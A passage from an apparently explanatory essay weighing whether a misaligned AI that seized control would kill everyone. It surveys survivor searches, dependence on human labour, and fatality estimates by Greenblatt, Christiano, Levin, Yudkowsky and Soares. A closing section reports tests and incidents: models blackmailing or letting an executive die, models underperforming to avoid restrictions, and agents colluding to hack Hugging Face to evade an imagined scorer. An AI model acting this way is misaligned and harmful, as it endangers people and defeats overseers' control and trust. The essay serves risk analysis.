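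Searching also takes effort. The first round eliminates 900 refuges on average and the fourth eliminates 0.9, so if every round takes the same effort, the fourth takes a thousand times as much effort per refuge as the first. An AI might decide that the last survivors were not worth the effort. According to AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament made this argument about people in remote places, who would be no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation.

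The search might also end early. If the AI had a 10% chance of breaking down or losing control before each round, it would have only a 53% chance of completing six rounds.

Other changes to the model favour the AI. The AI could also learn from each round, and a discovery that exposed one refuge might expose all of them. A family might stay hidden in a forest for years, but a population large enough to revive the species would need farmland, water and heat, which would make it much easier to find. People sealed in a bunker would eventually run out of food. For anyone to survive, a self-sustaining community would therefore have to get better at hiding as the AI got better at searching, and nobody has evidence on whether one could.

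### When nobody has to search

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI might not need to look for survivors to kill everyone. It accepts that people could live through a nuclear war or a pandemic, but likens a superintelligence in control of the world to a new technological civilisation. That civilisation's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Long before then, it might cover the land with factories and data centres or heat the planet until nothing could live on it. Even people in the most remote villages would die, whether or not the AI had noticed them.

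People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If energy use doubled 12 or 13 times, industry would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, which would warm the surface by roughly 50°C. That would take nearly 300 years if energy use grew by 3% a year, but less than 13 years if it doubled every year.

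MIRI thinks self-replicating machines could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Industry would have to double about every ten days, starting from today's energy use, to do that in four months through heat alone. Bacteria multiply much faster, but no industry has grown nearly that fast. The energy would also have to come mostly from sources such as nuclear fusion, because solar panels on the ground mainly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

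This version of the argument avoids the problem of hidden survivors, but it holds only if an AI has uncontested control and expands almost without limit. AISafety.info acknowledges that people might survive if they stopped a takeover partway through, or if the AI cared about them even a little.

### Machines that need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this point against Yudkowsky's image of everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers, who learned it by working alongside other engineers. An AI that killed these people without being able to replace them would destroy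 itself.

A clever AI might work out how to do the jobs of the workers it needs. AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be sure of this without practice, and that people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its aims. The AI also could not easily persuade or force the workers to cooperate, because they live all over the world. A reader objected that AI Impacts had made no effort to approach these problems as an AI would, and had missed obvious partial solutions.

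AI Impacts also assumes that the AI cares about surviving. An AI without long-term goals might not, although it would also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts acknowledges that some human killers intend to die with their victims.

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to mine materials, build chips and maintain power plants, and the intelligence to direct them. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

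The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a joint interview with Cotra, he put the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. Six years earlier he had written about delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to have worse problems, because they need dexterous hands and must run for years without expensive repairs.

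Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so progress in AI could make existing designs much more useful. She also expects companies to train AI on the skills of chip workers because it would be profitable. Lee is less sure, and suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

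Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks the number could fall to thousands before it reaches zero, while Lee thinks that mines, cables and other scattered equipment would keep it much higher. The number matters for AI takeover because an AI that needed only a few thousand helpers might be able to coerce or recruit them. For extinction, the number has to reach zero by the time the last helpers die.

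Dependence on human labour is therefore good protection against sudden extinction in the near future, but not necessarily against a slower process. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, accept in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. An AI could take control, keep the workers it needed and kill them after it had built their replacements. Until then, workers could strike, sabotage equipment or demand concessions. The AI would also have less time to search for survivors, because any power cut or broken machine could interrupt it.

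### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Critics can object that the argument is circular. If "superintelligence" means a system that can overcome any obstacle, then by definition it could overcome the difficulty of killing the last survivors, but the definition gives no reason to think such a system can exist. AISafety.info is open to this objection because it describes a superintelligence as "systematically overcoming any obstacles". A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the related criticism that the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

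The objection works against anyone who simply defines the AI as unbeatable. It is weaker against the five premises, because each could be false and people can look for evidence about it. For example, they can count how many workers a data centre depends on without first deciding whether AI could kill everyone.

A less obvious mistake is to confuse the ability to kill any one person with the ability to kill everyone. A police force might be able to catch any fugitive it concentrated on but still never catch them all. In a comment on The Argument, a reader gives the example of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria. People are far more intelligent than the mosquito and would benefit if it died out, but they are nowhere near eradicating it.

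The comparison with mosquitoes is limited because they breed in weeks and people have never devoted more than a small fraction of their resources to wiping them out. People did eradicate smallpox, partly by tracing outbreaks and vaccinating everyone nearby, and the last natural case was in 1977. Smallpox was easier to eliminate because it infected only humans and had visible symptoms. The two cases suggest that a more intelligent side can sometimes finish a systematic search, but that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

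Critics also ask for a believable account of how an AI would win. In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their own extinction scenario is not a prediction. Even if every event in a story is plausible, the whole story becomes less likely with each one added. A story that depends on ten events, each with an 80% chance, has only an 11% chance of happening as told. They believe the outcome is easier to predict than the route, since many routes lead to it.

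This is a fair reason not to demand an exact plan, but it helps only if most of the routes lead to extinction. Someone who expects AI to depend on people for decades, or to face strong opposition, could describe just as many routes that end in a failed takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence for the assumptions the routes share, such as that an AI could outthink every opponent and maintain its own machines.

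Even if the argument shows that an AI could kill everyone, it does not show that the AI would. Several governments have had the ability to kill hundreds of millions of people for decades and have not done so. Karnofsky sets motives aside but thinks that anyone who accepts the argument about ability should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not support a particular probability. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone. That claim depends on the AI's motives as well as its power.

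### Rival systems and human defences

Buterin objects that in *AI 2027* only the attacker benefits from advanced AI. One AI becomes immensely capable while people defend themselves with little more than bunkers and submarines. He concludes that a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if both sides had advanced AI.

Defenders have an advantage when an AI is trying to kill everyone rather than just win, because humanity survives if the defences hold in any one place with enough people. If ten countries each had an independent 20% chance of holding out, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them did. As with refuges, most of that advantage would disappear if the countries shared a weakness, such as the same defensive AI.

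Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between AI systems would protect people. If the systems had different aims from people and were willing to cooperate with one another, the ones people relied on for defence might join the attack. According to AISafety.info, several misaligned systems might hold one another back and leave people reasonably safe, or they might agree to divide the world between them. A conflict between AI systems could also kill people even if neither side was trying to.

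### How humanity might survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines how humanity could survive. Its argument for danger has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false. The paper describes four main ways they could survive, as well as several unusual cases. The table compares some of these with the five premises about a systematic killer.

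| Way of surviving | What happens | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building an extremely powerful AI | AI can overpower organised resistance |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research and the ban lasts | AI can overpower organised resistance, since nobody builds one that could |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying people | None, because the AI has the ability but does not use it |
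| Oversight | People reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them | AI can overpower organised resistance, or has unlimited time |
| Stalemate between AI systems | Misaligned systems are locked in a stable conflict with one another | AI can overpower organised resistance, or has unlimited time |
| Escape | People settle on other planets or live on spaceships that keep moving away | AI can find survivors wherever they are |

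Cappelen and colleagues class escape as a special form of alignment, because it works best if the AI is willing to leave part of space to people. None of their four main stories depends on AI still needing human labour. This is understandable, because they are asking about survival over thousands of years, and even Lee expects that need to end sooner.

They find problems with every story. A technical plateau would have to last even though companies are investing heavily in AI and its systems may help improve their successors. A ban would need rival countries to cooperate, although a serious accident might persuade them. If an AI made a clumsy first attempt to kill people, the survivors might ban the technology before it could try again. Alignment would have to withstand competition over resources and control. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up. A 0.1% chance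 of failure each year amounts to a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four main stories as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is

0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

If every layer has a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and if every layer has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. For someone who gives each layer a 5–25% chance, they report a range of roughly 24–81% for destruction. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

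They use the calculation to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who dismisses the danger, who must be very confident in at least one story or fairly confident in several. That is a reasonable challenge to people who have never asked why humanity would survive. But the calculation gives anything from 0.01% to 81%, depending on the starting estimates, so it cannot settle how large the danger is.

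The 6.25% figure covers more than human extinction, because Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic, long-lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. An AI that drove people into a few small reserves would satisfy their second premise, even if it never looked for those who had escaped. If a quarter of such disasters went on to kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 1.6%. The actual share depends on whether the AI could find the remaining people and do without their labour, and whether it would have any reason to kill them.

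## Whether an AI that had taken control would kill everyone

An AI able to kill everyone might still leave some or all people alive after taking control. Most estimates of what it would do are conditional on misaligned AI systems having already seized effectively all power, so the overall chance of extinction is lower.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate. In it, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

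Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them so drastically, without their consent, that they become someone else. He also counts people whose brains an AI copies into a computer (uploading), unless they consented or would accept it after reflection. He would not call it extinction if every human chose to leave their body behind.

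### Three reasons people might die

Killing people could help an AI win power or keep it. Greenblatt thinks this is more likely with weaker systems, because they would be less able to ensure victory without killing anyone. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone could not. He also argues that killing people would be easier than policing them forever. A reader replied that an AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

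In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt pointed out that human coups usually kill surprisingly few people, and that bloodshed often makes a coup less likely to succeed. Several readers objected that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not need any. He answered that some governments get their money from minerals and need very few of their citizens. But even those governments need buyers, and a massacre could lead to sanctions.

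Greenblatt also expects a large nuclear war to kill fewer than a quarter of all people, far fewer than the 5.3 billion famine deaths in the worst case that Robock and Xia modelled. If they are right, a takeover that began with a nuclear war would be much deadlier than he assumes.

An AI's industrial expansion could kill people without any attack, by heating the planet or destroying the living things they depend on. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Soares also imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, which would leave the Earth to freeze. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied to Soares that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a much more plausible cause of death.

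The AI might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to death. Because people feature so heavily in its training, it could acquire strange preferences about them, such as wanting everyone to approve of it, and rewire their brains to get that approval. Greenblatt considers this unlikely because he expects that an AI reflecting on its aims would settle on something less specific than the condition of currently living humans.

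### How the estimate adds up

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction, or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or transformed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Adding them counts some cases twice, since an AI might have more than one reason to kill everyone. If the causes were independent, the total would be 22.5%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

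In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%,

or about 4.2 billion of the people now alive.

The largest item, the 15% for industrial expansion, depends on whether the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive proves insufficient at 20%, which gives people a 68% chance of surviving the expansion (0.85 × 0.8). He then allows for a 30% chance that the AI cares about people a good deal more, which would overcome many of the obstacles. This lowers the 20% to 15% and raises the chance of survival to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. He guesses that this includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

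The estimate is very sensitive to the 85% chance of slight concern. One reader accepted the general argument but could not put that chance above 10–15%. At 15%, people would have only a 12% chance of surviving the expansion. If the same proportion of mass deaths ended in extinction, expansion alone would cause extinction in about 53% of takeovers, compared with Greenblatt's 15%.

### The cost of sparing humanity

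Greenblatt puts so much weight on slight concern because he thinks an AI would have to give up almost nothing to keep people alive. The AI could expand its industry at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

A delay matters to an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. This takes billions of years, and Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Christiano's estimate is similar, between a billionth and a trillionth. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and notes that most societies would spend more than that on many goals, including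 treating fictional characters well.

If this is right, an AI would only have to give up a very small share of its resources to keep people alive, which would not require kindness in any ordinary sense. A slightly concerned AI could boil the oceans and keep humanity in shelters, where people would survive but be permanently disempowered. Preserving the Earth would take more resources, though Greenblatt thinks probably still less than a billionth of the AI's total, while keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

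An AI would not have a reason to spare people merely because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave that much sunlight for people to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not send a stranger the money just because he could.

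Yudkowsky uses the analogy against people who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect humanity, and it works against that view. It does not show that an AI would have no wish to keep people alive. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI with all the power and no motive to spare people would let everyone die, but they disagree about whether an AI would have that motive.

### Where a little concern might come from

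Training might lead an AI to care a little about humans. In an exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people care a little about creatures too weak to help or harm them, and would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying those creatures' wishes. Evolution produced this concern without being directed toward it. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well, so Christiano saw no reason to be confident that they would end up with less than a millionth of humanity's kindness.

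He acknowledged that humans are only one example, and they differ from AI systems in a way that weakens his argument. Evolution shaped people's feelings before people were very clever, but developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. If kindness often made a system perform worse in training, the training could eventually remove it.

The other source is trade, which Greenblatt thinks accounts for roughly 60% of the case for slight concern, with the AI's own preferences accounting for the other 40%. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, an AI might spare humanity because it expects some distant civilisation to reward AIs that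 do so.

In a later comment, he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a sufficient incentive, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Someone who accepts the first figure but dismisses trade would therefore put the chance that the AI has too little reason to spare anyone at about 65%.

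Even a successful trade might not keep people alive. One reader compared the argument to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. That argument is weaker if there are many possible gods who want different things. Similarly, some aliens might trade for a free and healthy humanity, but others might prefer frozen specimens. Stored copies of people would take fewer resources to keep and could suit a wider range of buyers. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the aliens offering the most wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

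Partly because of this discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at 25%. If that last figure covers only expansion, his other two causes bring the total to about a third.

### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might have a preference that sounds humane and still satisfy it in ways that people would hate. If it wanted "people" to flourish and counted all animals nearly equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. If it granted everybody's wishes, somebody might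 wish for the end of humanity. Or it might preserve people in an altered form, just as conservationists might preserve nature but remove its parasites if they could.

These examples are better evidence for a bad future than for extinction. In several of them people survive, but in a world that never changes or under rules they cannot escape. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI is unlikely to have a preference this close to caring about people. But Soares has accepted that an AI might store human minds and sell them to aliens, and in his exchange with Christiano he was unsure whether his confidence that people would end up dead was above 90%. That is somewhat weaker than the near-certainty with which he and Yudkowsky usually warn the public.

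Another objection is that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like the idea of saving humanity but still let people die because it would rather have an extra galaxy. A billionth of everything within its reach could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

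Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, one that would lead the AI to give up a billionth of its resources however many it had. People often behave like this. He doubts that many would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they normally try to do the most good with what they have. His critics replied that this is a peculiarity of human minds that would be strange in a superintelligence. Evidence from existing AI systems can't settle the question, because none has faced such a choice.

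### Haste and competition

An AI's slight concern for people might also fail to protect them if the AI is impatient. If it valued each outcome half as much for every year it had to wait, a one-month delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 6%. That is more than 50 million times the billionth in Greenblatt's calculation. He points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, since a takeover takes time, and might accept a deal with people instead.

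Competition could have the same effect on a patient AI. Suppose that two rival systems each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, the other becomes twice as large and may win everything. They could avoid this by pausing together, which would set them back very little as a group, but Greenblatt allows that they might be unable to coordinate. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of a single indifferent AI killing people for their resources.

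An AI that had some wish to keep people alive might still neglect to do so. Large human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals that have little to do with their main business, even when the goals are cheap. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of an enormous industrial expansion might do better.

He intends his 20% to cover all of these failures. If rivalry between AIs raised it to 50%, and the chance of slight concern stayed at 85%, people would have about a 43% chance of surviving the expansion. The 20% figure could be the weakest part of the estimate, since several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI and nobody knows whether their systems would cooperate.

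### All or almost nothing

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves a small number of people in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which AI doesn't take over. If it does, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

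Levin argues that people would fight back rather than wait quietly while an AI boiled the oceans, so either they would defeat it early or it would have a reason to exterminate them. Levin also expects human defences to hold up to a point and then collapse, as when hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, or an army protects civilians until it loses. The German occupation of the Netherlands fits this pattern, but the Nazis already wanted to kill Dutch Jews before the Dutch army lost. Defeat by an AI would leave humanity equally exposed, but it would not give the AI a reason to go on killing.

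The comparison with plane crashes is less convincing. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, from which Levin infers that outcomes in between are rare. But passengers are all in the same aircraft, while people live on every continent. Larger disasters have killed very different shares of the populations they reached, and modelled deaths from nuclear famine range from 4% to 80% of humanity.

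Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. When existing systems defy people, they often seem confused or adopt a malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. But an irrational AI might also fail to carry out a sensible plan for killing people, which could save them.

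The 89% seems to assume that every takeover kills at least 1% of humanity. In that case takeovers make up 37% of all outcomes (29% + 8%), and if the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths are

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 89%.

If another 10% of outcomes were takeovers with almost no deaths, the figure would drop to about 70%. Someone who expects people to hand over power gradually and without a fight should therefore think Levin's estimate is too high.

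The two estimates also imply more similar patterns of deaths than they appear to. Greenblatt's 35% is the average share of people killed in takeovers without extinction, so it could describe a situation in which about two thirds of those takeovers kill almost nobody and a third kill almost everybody. Levin and Greenblatt's real disagreement is over how often a takeover would be deadly.

### Earlier estimates

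In 2023, Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for more capable systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. Deaths from a takeover accounted for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the other 9. Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. Christiano warned that his numbers had half a significant figure and that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66%.

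In 2023, Greenblatt initially estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that a takeover that killed that many would kill everyone. He later reduced the 50% to about 20%.

| Estimate | Extinction, given takeover | Deaths, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | No figure | 50% chance that most people die |
| Greenblatt, 2023, before revision | About 33% | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die |
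| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |
| Levin, 2026 | Up to about 78%, counting cases with a few captive survivors | About 89% of people on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Close to certain | Almost everyone |

Levin's 78% is 29% divided by 37%, so it depends on the same assumption about takeovers as the 89%. None of the estimates comes from a tested model, and Greenblatt's revisions show how easily they can change. Still, experienced researchers who all take the risk of takeover seriously disagree about whether it would lead to extinction. Greenblatt and Christiano both say this disagreement makes little difference to how much they worry, because they consider even the lower figures unacceptable.

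### Why an AI might avoid extermination

An AI that tried to kill everyone before it had secured control could be making a serious mistake. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay that considers such an attack from the AI's side, points out that nobody knows whether any method would work. More thorough preparation would make an attack more reliable but also give people more time to discover it. If the attack killed 100 million people and the survivors found out that the AI was responsible, they would probably shut it down and delete every copy they could find. An attack could also destroy the AI's own data centres or kill the workers who maintain them.

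The AI could instead bargain with people, pursue its aims in secret, or behave well for decades while they gave it more and more authority. If it did attack, it would only have to weaken humanity enough to grow faster than people could recover, and killing half of them might be enough. The essay also cites a scenario by the researcher Josh Clymer in which 3% of humanity survives but has no power left.

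An AI that waits risks letting a rival seize power first. If there are several misaligned systems, one might therefore accept a risky plan that it would otherwise reject. People could make such plans less attractive by keeping chip production dependent on human workers and tracking where the chips go, as the essay recommends.

Most of these disadvantages disappear once the AI has control, because people can no longer shut it down and it may have robots to do their work. But people may still be worth more to it alive.

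The economist Henry Thompson makes the most optimistic version of that case in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper treats a misaligned superintelligence as a ruler who wants what people produce and cares nothing for their welfare. If there are several such rulers and people can move between them, each has a reason not to take too much. If there is only one, it still loses future income by ruining its subjects. If it has no long-term interest in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live unless it pays for the extra in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

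A simple calculation shows how patience could protect people. Suppose that they produce goods worth *Y* each year. An AI can seize a whole year's output and leave them to die, or take a share *t* every year for ever. If it values each year's income at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's, the second option is worth

*tY* / (1 − *δ*),

which is more than *Y* whenever *δ* is greater than 1 − *t*. An AI that took half of what people made would therefore do better by keeping them alive as long as it valued next year's income at more than half of this year's.

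But this leaves out what the AI could do with the land, energy and materials that people use. If robots could produce 10*Y* a year with the same resources, the AI would lose by keeping people even if it took everything they made. Yudkowsky makes this objection to the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The principle assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

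*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down. A person working with a chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could get more variety by designing different AI minds than by keeping people. The argument is convincing for most kinds of work, but a superintelligence might still want to study people, though it would not need many of them for that.

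*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to the problem. In this theory, the terms of an agreement depend on what each side would have without one. Suppose people and an AI can produce 100 units together and split equally whatever they gain by cooperating. If each could produce 40 alone, the gain is 20 and each side ends up with 50. If the AI could produce 99 alone and people nothing, the gain is 1 and people receive half a unit, which might not be enough to live on.

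People would also need a way to hold the AI to the bargain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that agreements between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, but a sufficiently capable AI might be sure of winning. Once machines could replace human labour, people's survival would therefore depend on whether the AI cared about them or expected someone else to pay for their survival.

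## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Existing AI systems have broken into real companies without anyone asking them to, and in laboratory tests some have left a fictional person to die. Investigators have not found an AI system that was trying to kill people. Existing systems are far weaker than an AI that had taken control, so their behavior is poor evidence of what such an AI would do. It is better evidence about the four things RAND thought an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of causing it, control of physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive, and independence from human maintainers.

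### Leaving a person to die in a test

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful choices by AI systems that act on their own rather than just answer questions. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of the email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

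In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room where the air would soon be deadly. An automatic alarm would bring help, but the model could cancel it, as it was meant to do for false alarms. Most of the models would cancel the alarm and let the executive die.

The scenario was very artificial. The researchers left the models few choices besides failure and harm, and put all the important facts in a handful of emails. They knew of no similar case in real use. The percentages therefore describe how models behave under pressure designed to make them fail, not how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

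The models may also have realised that the story was fiction. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. One would expect the opposite result if the models were just playing along with a story, though a model's written conclusion doesn't prove what drives its behaviour.

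The Jerusalem Post reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests, and that explaining principles to the models as well as showing them good examples worked better than examples alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this training. But a perfect score on a well-known test is limited reassurance. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models: sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

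*ManagerBench* (2025) tested models acting as managers who had to choose between meeting a business target and keeping people safe. Many leading models consistently chose the harmful option, while others were so cautious that they did the job badly. The models' judgements of what was harmful matched those of human judges, so the harmful choices came from prioritising the target rather than failing to recognise harm.

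That distinction matters for AI takeover because teaching a model more about human values would not help if it already understood them and acted against them. However, a model can also take harmful actions for good reasons. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) varies what is at stake, from the model's continued operation to the lives of a hundred people. Impersonating an executive to save a hundred lives is less worrying than doing so to avoid replacement, but a simple count of harmful actions would treat them alike.

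### Help with biological weapons

People could also cause mass deaths with an AI that follows its instructions perfectly. AI companies test new models to see whether they could help a novice develop a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several companies could not rule this out for models they released in 2025, so they added extra safeguards. The review, which drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers from over 30 countries, found that models could provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it was hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still held people back.

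Safeguards on a model do not prove that it is dangerous. A company might add them because the model would make a novice likely to succeed, or because its tests were too crude to show that the model made no difference. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Even a definite finding that AI helps novices would be direct evidence about the chance of a deadly pandemic, not about extinction. It would matter more to the risk from a misaligned AI that wanted everyone dead, but that AI would also need a way to carry out the physical work.

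### Seven hundred agents and a company's servers

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters that proves it got in. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

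One agent found that it could leave notes for the others in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

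Agents write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators some evidence of their motives. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons for joining, but the investigators did not have time to check each classification.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To see or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
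| To find solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To get passwords or computing resources for general use | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

None of these aims was to hurt anyone, and the hundreds of agents involved did not need to attack a real company to get full marks on the test. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They attacked the company instead of submitting those flags because they thought the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the flags would have been accepted.

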